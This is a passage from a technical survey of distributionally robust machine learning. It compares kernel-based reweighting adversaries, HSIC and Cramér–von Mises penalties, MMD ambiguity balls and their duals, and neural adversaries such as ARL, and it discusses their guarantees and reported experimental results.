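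For $k\ge2$, the best possible rate is $n^{-1/2}$, the same as for a kernel ball of fixed radius, so faster estimation is no reason to prefer a kernel. The two adversaries have different targets, and the divergence results concern joint adversaries, whose worst risk depends only on the distribution of the loss, a single number. These results therefore need no smoothness assumption, and dimension matters only through the learner. However accurate the estimate is, it still includes label noise in the risk.

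## Using the kernel as a penalty or a distance

So far, the kernel has limited the adversary's weight function. Researchers also use kernels as a penalty that stands in for the adversary, and as a distance that limits how far the adversary may move the distribution. These three uses often share a name, but their guarantees differ. For a population $Q$ with density ratio $w$, the extra loss is

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\mathbb E_P[\ell]=\operatorname{Cov}_P(w(X),\ell).$$

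A kernel adversary limits the norm of $w$ and does not require the loss to be smooth. A dependence penalty trains the model until no smooth function of the inputs covaries with its errors, so reweighting has little effect. A kernel distance limits how much the average of any smooth function may change between $P$ and $Q$. This limit helps only if the loss is also smooth, but $Q$ does not need a density ratio with respect to $P$.

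| Use of the kernel | What must be smooth | Effect of a richer function space, at a fixed radius | Covers inputs missing from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel adversary | The weight function | Stronger adversary | No |
| Dependence penalty | The weight function and the loss | Guarantee covers more shifts | No |
| Distance between distributions | The loss, in the simplest bound | Weaker adversary | Yes |

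### Making the errors independent of the inputs

In *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, Greenfeld and Shalit (2020) assume that labels follow $Y=f^\star(X)+\varepsilon$, with noise independent of the inputs. They train a model $h$ to make $Y-h(X)$ as independent of $X$ as possible, because the residuals of the correct model are independent of $X$ under this assumption. The idea comes from causal inference, where researchers had used the same loss to find the direction of cause and effect.

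In their toy example, $X$ is 0 or 1 and $Y=X$. The learner chooses between a model that always predicts 1 and a model that predicts $x-0.01$. If fewer than one example in 10,000 has $X=0$, the constant model has the lower mean squared error. If the frequencies of 0 and 1 then swap, the constant model's error rises to almost 1, while the other model's stays at 0.0001. Training with an independence criterion selects the second model because that model's residual is 0.01 whatever the value of $X$.

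The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence with one kernel on the inputs and another on the residuals $r=y-h(x)$. Let $u_1,u_2,\dots$ and $v_1,v_2,\dots$ be complete sets of orthogonal unit-norm functions in the two function spaces. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\sum_{i,j}\operatorname{Cov}\big(u_i(X),v_j(r)\big)^2,\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2},$$

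where $K$ and $L$ are the Gram matrices of the inputs and the residuals, and $H$ is the centring matrix. The sample version is large when similar inputs tend to have similar residuals. With universal kernels on closed and bounded sets, the population value is zero only if the residuals are independent of the inputs.

Training works as follows:

1. Draw a mini-batch of $m$ examples and compute the residuals under the current model.
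2. Compute the two $m\times m$ Gram matrices.
3. Take a gradient step on $\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)/(m-1)^2$.
4. Repeat until convergence, then add the average training residual to every prediction.

The last step is necessary because adding a constant to all the predictions does not change HSIC. In simulations, Greenfeld and Shalit found that batches of 64 or 128 gave considerably worse models than batches of 32, even though the batch estimate has a bias of order $1/m$, which seems to favour large batches. They leave the reason open.

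If $L$ contains the products $\ell_i\ell_j$ of the losses, the trace in HSIC becomes $\ell^\top HKH\ell$. Its square root, divided by $n$, is the most that the centred kernel adversary with $R=1$ can add to the average loss. A richer kernel on the residuals covers many loss functions at once, so the penalty serves as a substitute for an adversary that chooses both the shift and the loss.

### What the HSIC bound covers

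Suppose the density ratio $w$ lies in the space of the input kernel, and a loss function $t$ lies in the space of the residual kernel. The root of HSIC is at least as large as the covariance between any two unit-norm functions, so

$$\mathbb E_Q[t(r)]-\mathbb E_P[t(r)]=\operatorname{Cov}\big(w(X),t(r)\big)\le\|w\|\,\|t\|\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}.$$

Greenfeld and Shalit state this bound without the square root, although they define HSIC as a squared norm. The toy example shows that the root is necessary. With 20% of the examples at $X=0$, a model that always predicts 1, and two Gaussian kernels of bandwidth one, the largest covariance between unit-norm functions is 0.20, but HSIC is only 0.041.

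The square root also weakens their learning guarantee. They prove that if the model class has low enough Rademacher complexity, the sample HSIC is within order $1/\sqrt n$ of its population value for every model at once. When HSIC is near zero, an error of that size can become an error of order $n^{-1/4}$ in its square root. For a single model fixed in advance, the argument for kernel averages in the previous section restores the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

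Two of their results concern squared error. The first bounds the variance of $f^\star(X)-h(X)$, which implies that a model with zero HSIC is correct up to a constant. The second bounds the worst mean squared error over the allowed shifts. The results require the residual kernel's space to contain, or at least approximate, the identity and square functions. The Gaussian kernel used in the experiments has a space that contains neither, because both functions are unbounded on the line, and the norms of the approximations grow without limit as they improve. The second bound does apply to the loss $1-e^{-r^2}$, which is close to squared error for small residuals and levels off at 1. It applies because the constant 1 doesn't affect the covariance, and the remaining term, $-e^{-r^2}$, has norm 1 under the kernel $\exp(-(r-r')^2)$.

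Greenfeld and Shalit also bound the average loss on any subset $A$ of the inputs that contains at least a share $c$ of the population. If some function $s$ in the input kernel's space, with norm at most $M_F$, is within $\delta$ of the indicator of $A$ at every input, the corrected bound is

$$\mathbb E[t(r)\mid X\in A]\le\frac{M_F\,\|t\|\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}}{c}+\Big(1+\frac{2\delta}{c}\Big)\mathbb E[t(r)].$$

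Suppose $c=20\%$, the average loss is 0.1, $\delta=0.01$ and the product in the numerator is 0.01. The bound is then 0.16, whereas the average loss and the group's size alone give a bound of $0.1/0.2=0.5$.

This improvement disappears for a group such as "everyone over 60" when age is continuous. A continuous function must differ from the group's indicator by at least one half somewhere near the cutoff, so $\delta\ge\frac12$ and the last term alone is larger than the simple bound. The theorem therefore helps with categories and well-separated clusters, but not with sharp cuts through continuous data. For losses of at most $M$, averaging the approximation error over inputs instead of taking its worst case removes the problem, because few people are close to the cutoff.

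The assumption about the noise matters more in practice. If labels are noisier at some inputs than at others, even the correct model's residuals depend on the input, and minimising HSIC can pull the learner away from that model. Classification with uncertain labels always has this problem. Where a model correctly predicts a 30% chance, its residuals are 0.7 and −0.3, but where it correctly predicts 70%, they are 0.3 and −0.7. Greenfeld and Shalit justify the classification version differently. They note that the residual is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's outputs, so independence means that every group of inputs pushes the model in the same direction.

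### Experiments with the HSIC loss

Greenfeld and Shalit first fitted linear models to simulated data with 100 inputs and between 32 and 8,192 training examples. The training inputs were uniform and the test inputs Gaussian, a shift the theory does not cover because Gaussian inputs can fall outside the training range. Training with HSIC did about as well as the loss best suited to the noise, which is squared error for Gaussian noise and absolute error for Laplacian noise. It did better than mismatched losses, especially in small samples.

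A second test used 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals. A linear model learned from three seasons of a year and predicted the fourth. HSIC had the lowest residual variance, or tied for it, in six of eight tests, but the reported variances average 29.9 for both HSIC and ordinary least squares. HSIC did worse in the easiest season of each year (16.0 against 15.4, and 30.7 against 29.8) and slightly better in the others, with its largest gain in the hardest season (40.8 against 41.7). This is the trade-off expected of a robust method, but it is small. Residual variance also does not capture any constant error in the new season, which would matter to anyone using the predictions.

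The results on microscope images of cells are stronger. The task was to identify which of seven fluorescent proteins stained a cell. Four test sets differed from the training data to increasing degrees. The table gives error rates averaged over the classes, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Test images | Cross-entropy | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training source | 1.6% | 0.8% |
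| Same plates, different wells | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Different plates and days | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| Different day and microscope | 6.2% | 4.7% |

HSIC reduced errors on every test set, but the largest relative reduction was on images with no shift, so some of the benefit probably comes from better training in general. The two methods also used different learning rates. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, HSIC did better than cross-entropy with every network type tested, but accuracy still fell sharply. Rotated digits are new inputs, so no reweighting bound explains HSIC's advantage there.

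### A penalty that equals a worst risk

HSIC gives an upper bound on the damage from a shift. Yang and colleagues, whose method mentioned earlier weights examples by the rank of the model's own prediction, instead start from a statistical test of whether a model's error changes with its prediction. They prove that the resulting penalty equals a worst-case risk.

Let $u\in[0,1]$ be the rank of a prediction, from lowest to highest. Let $\psi(u)$ be the mean squared error at that rank minus the overall mean squared error, and let $\Psi(u)=\int_0^u\psi(v)\,dv$ be the running total of these differences from the lowest rank up to $u$. The Cramér–von Mises penalty is $\mathcal T=\int_0^1\Psi(u)^2\,du$, which is zero only if the mean squared error is the same at every rank.

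The adversary uses weights $1+f(u)-\int f$, where $f(1)=0$ and $\|f\|^2=\int f'(u)^2du$. These functions form an RKHS with kernel $1-\max(u,v)$. The change in risk is $\int\psi f$, and integration by parts turns it into $-\int\Psi f'$, because $\Psi(0)$ and $f(1)$ are both zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\|f\|\sqrt{\mathcal T}$. Subtracting the cost $\|f\|^2/(4\lambda)$ and choosing the best norm gives

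$$\max_f\Big\{\text{reweighted risk}-\frac{\|f\|^2}{4\lambda}\Big\}=\text{average risk}+\lambda\,\mathcal T.$$

For example, suppose the mean squared error is 1 in the lower half of the predictions and 3 in the upper half. Then $\Psi$ falls to $-\frac12$ in the middle and returns to zero, and $\mathcal T=\frac1{12}$. At $\lambda=1$, the worst-case weights rise smoothly from 0.75 at the lowest prediction to 1.25 at the highest. The reweighted risk is 2.17 and the penalty is 0.08, so the objective is 2.08. The weights stay non-negative up to $\lambda=4$, although the general condition proved by Yang and colleagues guarantees this only up to $\lambda=0.87$.

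Computing the penalty only requires sorting the predictions, which takes about $n\log n$ operations. But ranks change abruptly when two predictions swap places, so gradient training needs a smoothed version, which the theorems do not cover.

Yang and colleagues also aim to recover the causal relationship between inputs and labels by letting $\lambda$ grow, which requires stronger assumptions. If inputs and labels are jointly Gaussian, the residuals of ordinary least squares are already independent of the inputs, so the penalty is zero and every $\lambda$ gives the same model. That model is fine under covariate shift but may not be causal. On gene-perturbation data from human cells, combining the penalty with a method that uses several observed environments gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

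### A ball of distributions around the sample

Staib and Jegelka use the kernel to measure distance. Their adversary may choose any distribution $Q$ within maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) $\varepsilon$ of the sample. A distribution's kernel average $\mu_Q=\mathbb E_Q[k(\cdot,Z)]$ represents it as a single function, where $Z$ is a whole data point, and the MMD between two distributions is the norm of the difference between their kernel averages. If the loss $\ell$ itself lies in the RKHS, the reproducing property gives $\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\langle\ell,\mu_Q\rangle$, so

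$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\ell]=\langle\ell,\mu_Q-\mu_{\hat P}\rangle\le\varepsilon\,\|\ell\|,$$

where $\hat P$ is the sample distribution. The worst risk over the ball is therefore at most the average loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the norm of the loss. The penalty depends on how rough the loss is, whereas a kernel adversary's depends on how the losses line up with the inputs.

If the ball contains the population, the worst risk over the ball is an upper bound on the population risk. Setting every loss to one in the previous section's proof shows that, for a Gaussian kernel, a ball around the sample with radius $(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)})/\sqrt n$ contains the population with probability at least $1-\delta$. This radius is 0.034 for 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$. Staib and Jegelka use a slightly larger constant. Whenever the ball contains the population, the bound holds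 for every model at once, including one trained on the sample.

A divergence ball around the sample contains only reweightings of the sample points, so it never contains a continuous population. A Wasserstein ball, which limits the average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into another, can contain one but may need a very large radius. In $d$ dimensions, a typical new point is about $n^{-1/d}$ from its nearest sample point, and some probability has to travel that far. With ten inputs, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with 4 times for MMD. This comparison understates Wasserstein methods, because a useful guarantee does not always require the ball to contain the population. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists several lines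 of work that avoid this requirement.

MMD does not remove the effect of dimension either. In the previous section's example with ten inputs, a loss with root mean square 1 has norm at least 32, so even with a radius of 0.034 the bound adds at least $0.034\times32\approx1.1$.

Staib and Jegelka apply the bound to kernel ridge regression without label noise. Even if the model $g$ and the target $h$ lie in a Gaussian kernel's space, their squared difference may not. It does lie in the space of a Gaussian kernel with the bandwidth divided by $\sqrt2$, and its norm there is at most $\|g-h\|^2$. If both norms are at most $\Lambda$, the population error exceeds the sample error by at most

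$$\frac{8\Lambda^2}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

For $\Lambda=1$ and 10,000 examples, this is 0.18, compared with 0.13 from the standard bound. The robust formulation recovers an ordinary generalisation guarantee with a slightly worse constant. It also leads to a new penalty on the norm of $g^2$. When tuned well, this penalty gave lower error than the usual one in a small simulation.

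### What the bound leaves out

The bound takes the worst case over all functions within $\varepsilon$ of the sample's kernel average, and many of these functions are not the kernel average of any probability distribution. Suppose there are only two possible data points, so far apart that their kernel value is zero. Each has probability 1/2, and their losses are 1 and 0. The norm of the loss is 1, so at $\varepsilon=1$ the bound is 1.5, although no distribution can have a risk above 1.

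Part of the excess comes from ignoring that probabilities add up to one. Subtracting a constant from the loss and adding it back doesn't change the expected loss under a real distribution, but it can reduce the norm. Subtracting 0.5 from both losses reduces the norm to 0.71 and the bound to 1.21. The rest of the excess comes from allowing negative probabilities. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, where the worst distribution is still non-negative, the corrected bound of 0.85 is exact.

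A loss outside the RKHS has no finite norm, so the bound does not apply. This is always the case with a bounded kernel and an unbounded loss, such as squared error on the whole line. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that the worst-case risk itself can then be infinite. If the kernel satisfies $k(z,z)\le\kappa^2$, replacing a share $t$ of a distribution with anything else moves the distribution by at most $2\kappa t$. Even the ball of radius 0.034 therefore allows the adversary to place 1.7% of the probability on any outlier, at any distance. One must restrict the set of possible data points or bound the loss.

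### The exact dual

*Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* removes the gaps in this bound. It covers a loss up with a function from the RKHS plus a constant, and then bounds the risk of the cover. Suppose $\ell(z)\le f_0+f(z)$ at every possible data point $z$. For any distribution $Q$ in the ball,

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\le f_0+\mathbb E_Q[f]\le f_0+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i)+\varepsilon\|f\|.$$

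The duality theorem shows that the smallest value of the right-hand side equals the worst risk if the loss satisfies a mild continuity condition and the set of distributions has an interior. The loss no longer has to lie in the RKHS. The constant $f_0$ accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, and the inequality accounts for the constraint that they are non-negative. In the two-point example at $\varepsilon=1$, the constant cover $f_0=1$, $f=0$ gives the correct worst risk of 1. The best cover equals the loss wherever the worst distribution puts probability. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, training the model and finding the cover form one convex problem.

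The theorem applies to any closed convex set of kernel averages, not only to balls. If the kernel is a second-order polynomial and the set contains only the sample's kernel average, the adversary may choose any distribution with the same first two moments as the sample.

When the kernel defines a distance, a richer function space weakens the adversary, which is the opposite of its effect on weight functions. The usual advice to shrink the RKHS to weaken the adversary is therefore wrong here. A linear kernel compares only means, so it gives zero distance between any two normal distributions with mean zero, and the adversary can make the variance arbitrarily large. If the space contains only the zero function, the distance between any two distributions is zero, and the adversary can put all its probability on the worst data point. At the other extreme, the space of all bounded functions lets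 the cover equal the loss, and the dual is no simpler than the original problem.

The inequality is hard to enforce because it must hold at infinitely many points. Checking it only at the sample points can badly understate the worst risk. In one of the paper's examples, the only sample point is 0, the loss is $\max(0,|\theta+z|-1)$, and the radius is $\sqrt{2-2/e}\approx1.12$. The relaxed problem, which checks the inequality only at 0, accepts $\theta=0$ with a worst risk of zero. The paper points out that a distribution split evenly between 0 and 2 lies in the ball and has a risk of 0.5. A distribution entirely at 2 lies on the edge of the ball and has a risk of 1. In practice, programs also check the inequality at other points, on a grid or drawn at random, but can still miss the worst ones.

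### Other classes of test functions

MMD belongs to a family of distances called integral probability metrics, which compare averages over a class of test functions $\mathcal F$:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]\big|.$$

If the function class used to compare two distributions is the unit ball of an RKHS, the resulting distance is MMD. Functions with slope at most 1 give a Wasserstein distance, and indicators of all sets give total variation. The class can also consist of neural networks with bounded weights, and generative adversarial networks use this kind of comparison to train a generator. Husain's *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs* connects these networks to robust optimisation.

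The covering argument carries over almost unchanged. If $\ell\le f_0+\lambda f$ everywhere for some $f$ in $\mathcal F$ and $\lambda\ge0$, the worst risk over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is at most $f_0+\lambda\big(\frac1n\sum_i f(z_i)+\varepsilon\big)$. *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* presents the best such bound as the dual for general classes. For neural networks, it is doubtful that this bound equals the worst risk, because an average of two networks may not be in the class. Adding all such averages to the class leaves the distance unchanged but allows better covers. A single network still gives a valid upper bound if it covers the loss at every possible data point, which is hard to verify.

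Networks used as test functions compare distributions, whereas a neural adversary's network outputs the weights. A larger class of test networks can tell more distributions apart, so a ball of fixed radius contains fewer distributions. The radius needed to contain the population distribution depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, and it falls as $1/\sqrt n$ if the complexity does.

Fang and colleagues take this idea to its limit by using the learner's own losses as the test functions. Their adversary may choose any distribution with a capped second moment, provided that every candidate model's expected loss exceeds its sample average by at most $\varepsilon$. The constraint is one-sided because lower losses do no harm. A radius $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for the set to contain the population distribution, and the method extends to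 heavy-tailed, time-dependent and corrupted data. By construction, no model's worst-case risk exceeds its average loss by more than $\varepsilon$. This is useful for certifying performance on the training distribution, but users can't estimate from it how much a future shift would raise the loss, because they have to supply that amount themselves as $\varepsilon$.

### Certifying the training distribution or preparing for a shift

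A ball just large enough to contain the training population is usually far too small to contain a future one. In the earlier example, 20% of patients are over 60. If the two age groups form tight, distant clusters under a Gaussian kernel, raising the older share to 60% moves the distribution by $0.4\sqrt2\approx0.57$, about 16 times the certification radius for 10,000 examples. A ball with that certification radius allows the share to change by only 2.4 percentage points, and by even less as more data is collected.

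Enlarging the ball to 0.57 includes the shift, but it also includes many other distributions and lets the adversary move 40% of the probability to the single worst data point. If the average loss is 0.1 and the largest possible loss is 1, the worst risk is at least $0.6\times0.1+0.4=0.46$. The centred adversary with the Pearson kernel on age group and $R=1$ also allows the older share to reach 60%, but its worst risk is only 0.15 if the average losses are 0.075 for younger patients and 0.2 for older ones. If the kernel compares labels too, the larger ball contains distributions with different labels for the same inputs, so the adversary can exploit label noise again. Limiting the weight function is the better choice for a future change in the mix of people already in the data.

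The distance is more useful when the new population may contain inputs that are missing from the data. If the new population is within MMD $\rho$ of the old one, then with high probability a ball of radius $\rho$ plus the certification radius contains it, and the worst risk over the ball is an upper bound on the risk in the new population. The value of $\rho$ has to come from outside the sample, for example from earlier changes between hospitals. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) uses the kernel duality theorem for decisions under this kind of shift.

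The experiments in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* test such shifts. In a least-squares problem with an uncertain parameter, the training data were ten values between −0.5 and 0.5, and the test range was up to five times as wide. Ordinary training performed quickly worse as the range widened. Protecting against every possible value was the most robust but less accurate when there was little shift, and the kernel method fell in between. The kernel method's guarantee did not cover the widest test ranges, which went beyond its assumed interval of −1 to 1. Results were similar for a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones under adversarial changes to the pixels. According to the paper, existing statistical guarantees for choosing the radius do not apply directly when the test distribution has shifted.

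The centre of the ball matters as well as its radius. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) studies training data that contain outliers when the test data do not. It centres an MMD ball on the predictions of a fitted statistical model that resists outliers. In a portfolio problem with 100 observations and 10% contamination, a ball around the raw sample did much worse than this one at radii below 0.2 and about as well at larger radii. This fits the contamination bound, under which replacing 10% of a distribution moves it by at most 0.2 when $\kappa=1$. In the paper's inventory experiments without contamination, older Bayesian methods did better than both, so the extra robustness hurts performance when the data are clean.

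## Building and training a neural adversary

A neural adversary needs no Gram matrix and can take text or images directly as input. But no formula gives its worst-case weighting, so it must be trained by gradient steps while the learner is also changing. Three designs from 2020 to 2022 differ in what the network outputs: a score, the probability of an example, or a log density ratio. All three networks take the label as well as the input, so they are joint adversaries. Only the network's limited capacity and training keep it from putting its weight on individual noisy examples.

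### A score between 0 and 1

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, introduced adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) to protect groups, such as races or sexes, that the data do not record. The learner minimises and the adversary maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,\ell_i,\qquad \lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j},$$

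where $f_i$ is the network's output for example $i$, between 0 and 1. The sum in the denominator runs over the dataset or the current batch.

These weights average two. Halving them makes the average one and gives $w_i=\frac12+\frac12f_i/\bar f$, where $\bar f$ is the average score, so the objective is an equal mix of the ordinary average loss and the loss under the adversary's distribution. No example can fall below half its ordinary weight, but there is no explicit upper limit. If one example in a batch of 256 has a score of 1 and the others have scores of almost zero, that example's weight is about 128.

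The learner and adversary take turns training, as with a kernel adversary, but a neural adversary takes a gradient step instead of solving for its worst weighting. In the experiments by Lahoti and colleagues, the learner had two hidden layers and the adversary was linear, with a sigmoid to keep its output between 0 and 1. They write that a linear adversary did best on their small datasets and that a more expressive one risks overfitting to outliers, but they print no results for deeper adversaries to support this practical advice.

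On Adult, a census dataset used to predict high incomes, a linear adversary produced weights $\lambda_i$ in two clusters, near 1 and 4. Misclassified people got high weights, but so did high earners whom the model classified correctly. This is a limitation of linear scores, which add a term for the inputs to a term for the label. If such a score raises the weight of low earners who look rich and of high earners who look poor, it must also raise the weight of high earners who look rich.

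Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on Adult, on LSAC (predicting who passes the bar exam) and on COMPAS (predicting rearrest within two years). For each combination of race and sex, they measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. They compared ARL with a joint adversary that has no network and weights examples by their loss alone. The table shows the version tuned for overall AUC.

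| Dataset and group | Ordinary training | Weighting by loss alone | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, worst group | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Adult, smallest group | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| LSAC, worst group | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| LSAC, smallest group | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS, worst group | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |
| COMPAS, smallest group | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.785 |

The largest gain is for the smallest group in Adult, and most of it probably comes from balancing the labels. Only 23% of people in Adult have high incomes. Fixed weights that balanced the groups raised this group's AUC from 0.875 to just 0.883, but fixed weights that balanced groups and labels together raised it to 0.932, close to ARL's 0.942. The other gains are about one percentage point, and on COMPAS the worst group did worse than under ordinary training.

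Lahoti and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to noisy labels and to groups that are hard to identify from the other data. A linear model given the inputs and labels predicted race with 90% accuracy on Adult, 94% on LSAC and 61% on COMPAS. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing each group's share of the data, because a model that always predicts "white" is right 90% of the time in a dataset that is 90% white.

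### A generative model of the hard examples

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, used a language model as the adversary. It assigns a probability $q_\psi(x,y)$ to every pair of text and label, and the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\psi:\ \mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|p)\le\kappa}\ \mathbb E_{q_\psi}[\ell(\theta;x,y)].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence limits how far the adversary may move from the training distribution $p$. An adversary that puts equal weight on a share $\alpha$ of the data and none on the rest has a divergence of $\log(1/\alpha)$.

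A learner trained on text sampled from the adversary could end up learning from nonsense. Michel and colleagues therefore kept the real training examples and weighted each one by $q_\psi(x,y)/q_{\psi_0}(x,y)$, where $q_{\psi_0}$ is the same language model fitted to the training data. The adversary starts at $\psi_0$, so all weights start at 1. The average weight can drift from 1 unless $q_{\psi_0}$ matches the training distribution, so it is worth logging.

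Direct gradient ascent on the weighted loss was unstable, so the adversary got a different objective. With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ in place of the limit, the best distribution is roughly proportional to $p\,e^{\ell/\tau}$. The adversary fits this target by weighted maximum likelihood, minimising

$$-\frac1Z\,\mathbb E_p\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\log q_\psi(x,y)\big],$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\ell/\tau}$ over the last few batches. In effect, the language model keeps training on the real examples, with much more weight on those that the learner gets wrong. Both players update at the same time.

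The new objective improved accuracy and reduced variation across runs on a toy problem with two groups in a ratio of 1 to 50, where a linear model can't fit both. The original game without a KL limit diverged, and the worse group's accuracy stayed at 50%, the same as under ordinary training. Adding a KL limit raised that accuracy to 58%, with a standard deviation of 9 points across runs. The new objective raised it to 64%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

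On a sentiment dataset, the temperature $\tau$ mattered less than the adversary's learning rate. Changing $\tau$ tenfold in either direction moved the worst group's validation accuracy by at most 5 points, while changing the learning rate by the same factor lowered it by 16 to 19 points. At $\tau=0.01$, the usual setting, an example whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 22,000 times its target weight, so the target puts nearly all its weight on the examples with the highest loss. A low learning rate seems to keep the adversary from reaching this target.

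### A network for the log density ratio

Language models are expensive to train, and similar models for images proved too slow for these experiments. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, therefore had the network output the log density ratio directly, up to a constant. The weights are proportional to $e^{f(x,y)}$, as in the log-ratio form of the kernel adversary, with a network in place of the kernel function and a KL limit in place of the limit on the norm:

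$$\min_\theta\ \max_{r\,\propto\,e^{f}}\ \mathbb E_p[r\,\ell]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\mathbb E_p[r]=1,\quad \mathbb E_p[r\log r]\le\kappa.$$

Enforcing the mean-one condition exactly would require running the network on the whole dataset at every step. In practice, the method normalises within each batch of $n$ examples and replaces the KL limit with a penalty:

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{f_j}},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n\tilde r_i\,\ell_i-\tau\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde r_i\log\tilde r_i.$$

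The learner takes a gradient descent step on this objective while the adversary takes an ascent step. The adversary has a similar architecture to the learner, and the only new setting to tune is $\tau$. If the adversary could assign any value to each example, the objective would be maximised by $\tilde r_i$ proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, which weights examples by their loss alone.

Normalising the weights within each batch weakens the adversary when the hard group is small. Suppose that the group makes up 5% of the data and that the network gives each member 19 times the weight of any other example. The group then carries half of the weight over the whole dataset. But 81% of batches of 4 contain no member of the group, and in those batches the other examples share all the weight. On average, the group carries 16% of the weight in batches of 4, compared with 46% in batches of 64.

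Michel and colleagues measured this effect on the sentiment dataset. The worst group's accuracy was about 38% with batches of 4 or 8 and between 42% and 44% with batches of 16 to 128. They also tried replacing normalisation with a penalty on the average weight, but this did slightly worse and added another setting to tune.

### Selecting a model without group labels

The learner and the adversary both keep changing, so the last model is not necessarily the best. Lahoti and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size by overall AUC in cross-validation. This worked acceptably on their datasets, where overall and group performance mostly rose together, but it can fail completely when the two conflict. In the 2021 experiments on the sentiment dataset, selecting the checkpoint with the best average validation accuracy gave a model with 0% accuracy on the worst group.

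Michel and colleagues instead reuse the adversaries from the training run:

1. After each epoch, save the model and record the weights that the adversary gives to the validation examples.
2. Discard any adversary whose KL divergence on the validation data exceeds $\log 10$, the divergence of an adversary that selects a tenth of the data.
3. Find each model's highest weighted validation error over the remaining adversaries.
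4. Keep the model for which this highest error is lowest.

A version that uses fewer computing resources stores only the best model so far and compares each new model with it. On the sentiment dataset, it reached 32% worst-group accuracy, whereas selection with known groups reached 51%. The highest error over a list of saved adversaries is only a lower bound on the worst risk, so if every adversary in the run missed a group, the selection step misses it too.

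Having even a few group labels can matter more than training with an adversary. On a dataset of 100,000 tweets labelled for toxicity, training with the generative adversary reached 30% worst-group accuracy without group labels. Ordinary training reached 34% when group labels in the validation set were used to choose the checkpoint, and training with the generative adversary and the same labels reached 48%.

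### Results on text and images

Michel and colleagues made the sentiment dataset, BiasedSST, by adding the word "so" to the start of 95% of negative film reviews and 5% of positive ones. A model that relies on this cue is right about 95% of the time overall but almost always wrong on positive reviews that begin with "so".

FDCL18 and DWMW17 contain tweets labelled for toxicity, with groups defined by label and dialect. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird, and in CelebA, blond hair correlates with being female. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, averaged over five runs.

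| Dataset | Ordinary training | Weighting by loss, KL limit | Generative adversary | Likelihood-ratio adversary | Training with known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedSST | 2% | 28% | 35% | 51% | 68% |
| FDCL18 | 20% | 18% | 30% | 54% | 55% |
| DWMW17 | 53% | 54% | 69% | – | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 72% | – | 73% | 86% |
| CelebA | 40% | 43% | – | 56% | 89% |

The likelihood-ratio adversary nearly matched training with known groups on FDCL18 but was far behind on CelebA. On Waterbirds, its advantage over weighting by loss was 1.3 points, less than the standard deviation across runs. Average accuracy fell from 95% to 87% on BiasedSST and from 82% to 77% on FDCL18.

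In all of these datasets, the label helps define the groups, which favours adversaries that are given the label. On BiasedSST, an adversary given only the text would have to infer positive sentiment from it to find the hard group. These results therefore don't show how well a neural adversary would do under covariate shift.

Label noise also reduced accuracy less with the neural adversaries than with methods that weight examples by loss. Replacing 10% of the labels in BiasedSST with random ones lowered average accuracy by about 5 points with the likelihood-ratio adversary and by about 20 with the loss-weighting methods. Positive reviews that begin with "so" make up about 2.5% of the data, but they were 9% of the top tenth of examples ranked by loss and 26% of the top tenth ranked by the network's weights.

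A smaller network does not always make a weaker adversary. A one-layer recurrent model was a much poorer language model than the transformer, yet worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST was 44% with the recurrent model as the generative adversary and 35% with the transformer. The two runs were tuned differently, so the comparison is rough. Together with the learning-rate results, it suggests that performance depends on how closely the adversary fits individual losses, which both training and size affect.

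### A rerun of ARL in 2026

More recent evidence on ARL is less favourable. *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification* (Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) compares ARL, run from its original code, with standard models and the paper's own method, SPECTRE. The tests use census data from 20 US states, COMPAS and German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. SPECTRE's adversary may choose any distribution whose average random Fourier features stay close to those of the sample. SPECTRE is therefore related to the kernel-distance methods in the previous section, and its adversary is not limited to reweighting.

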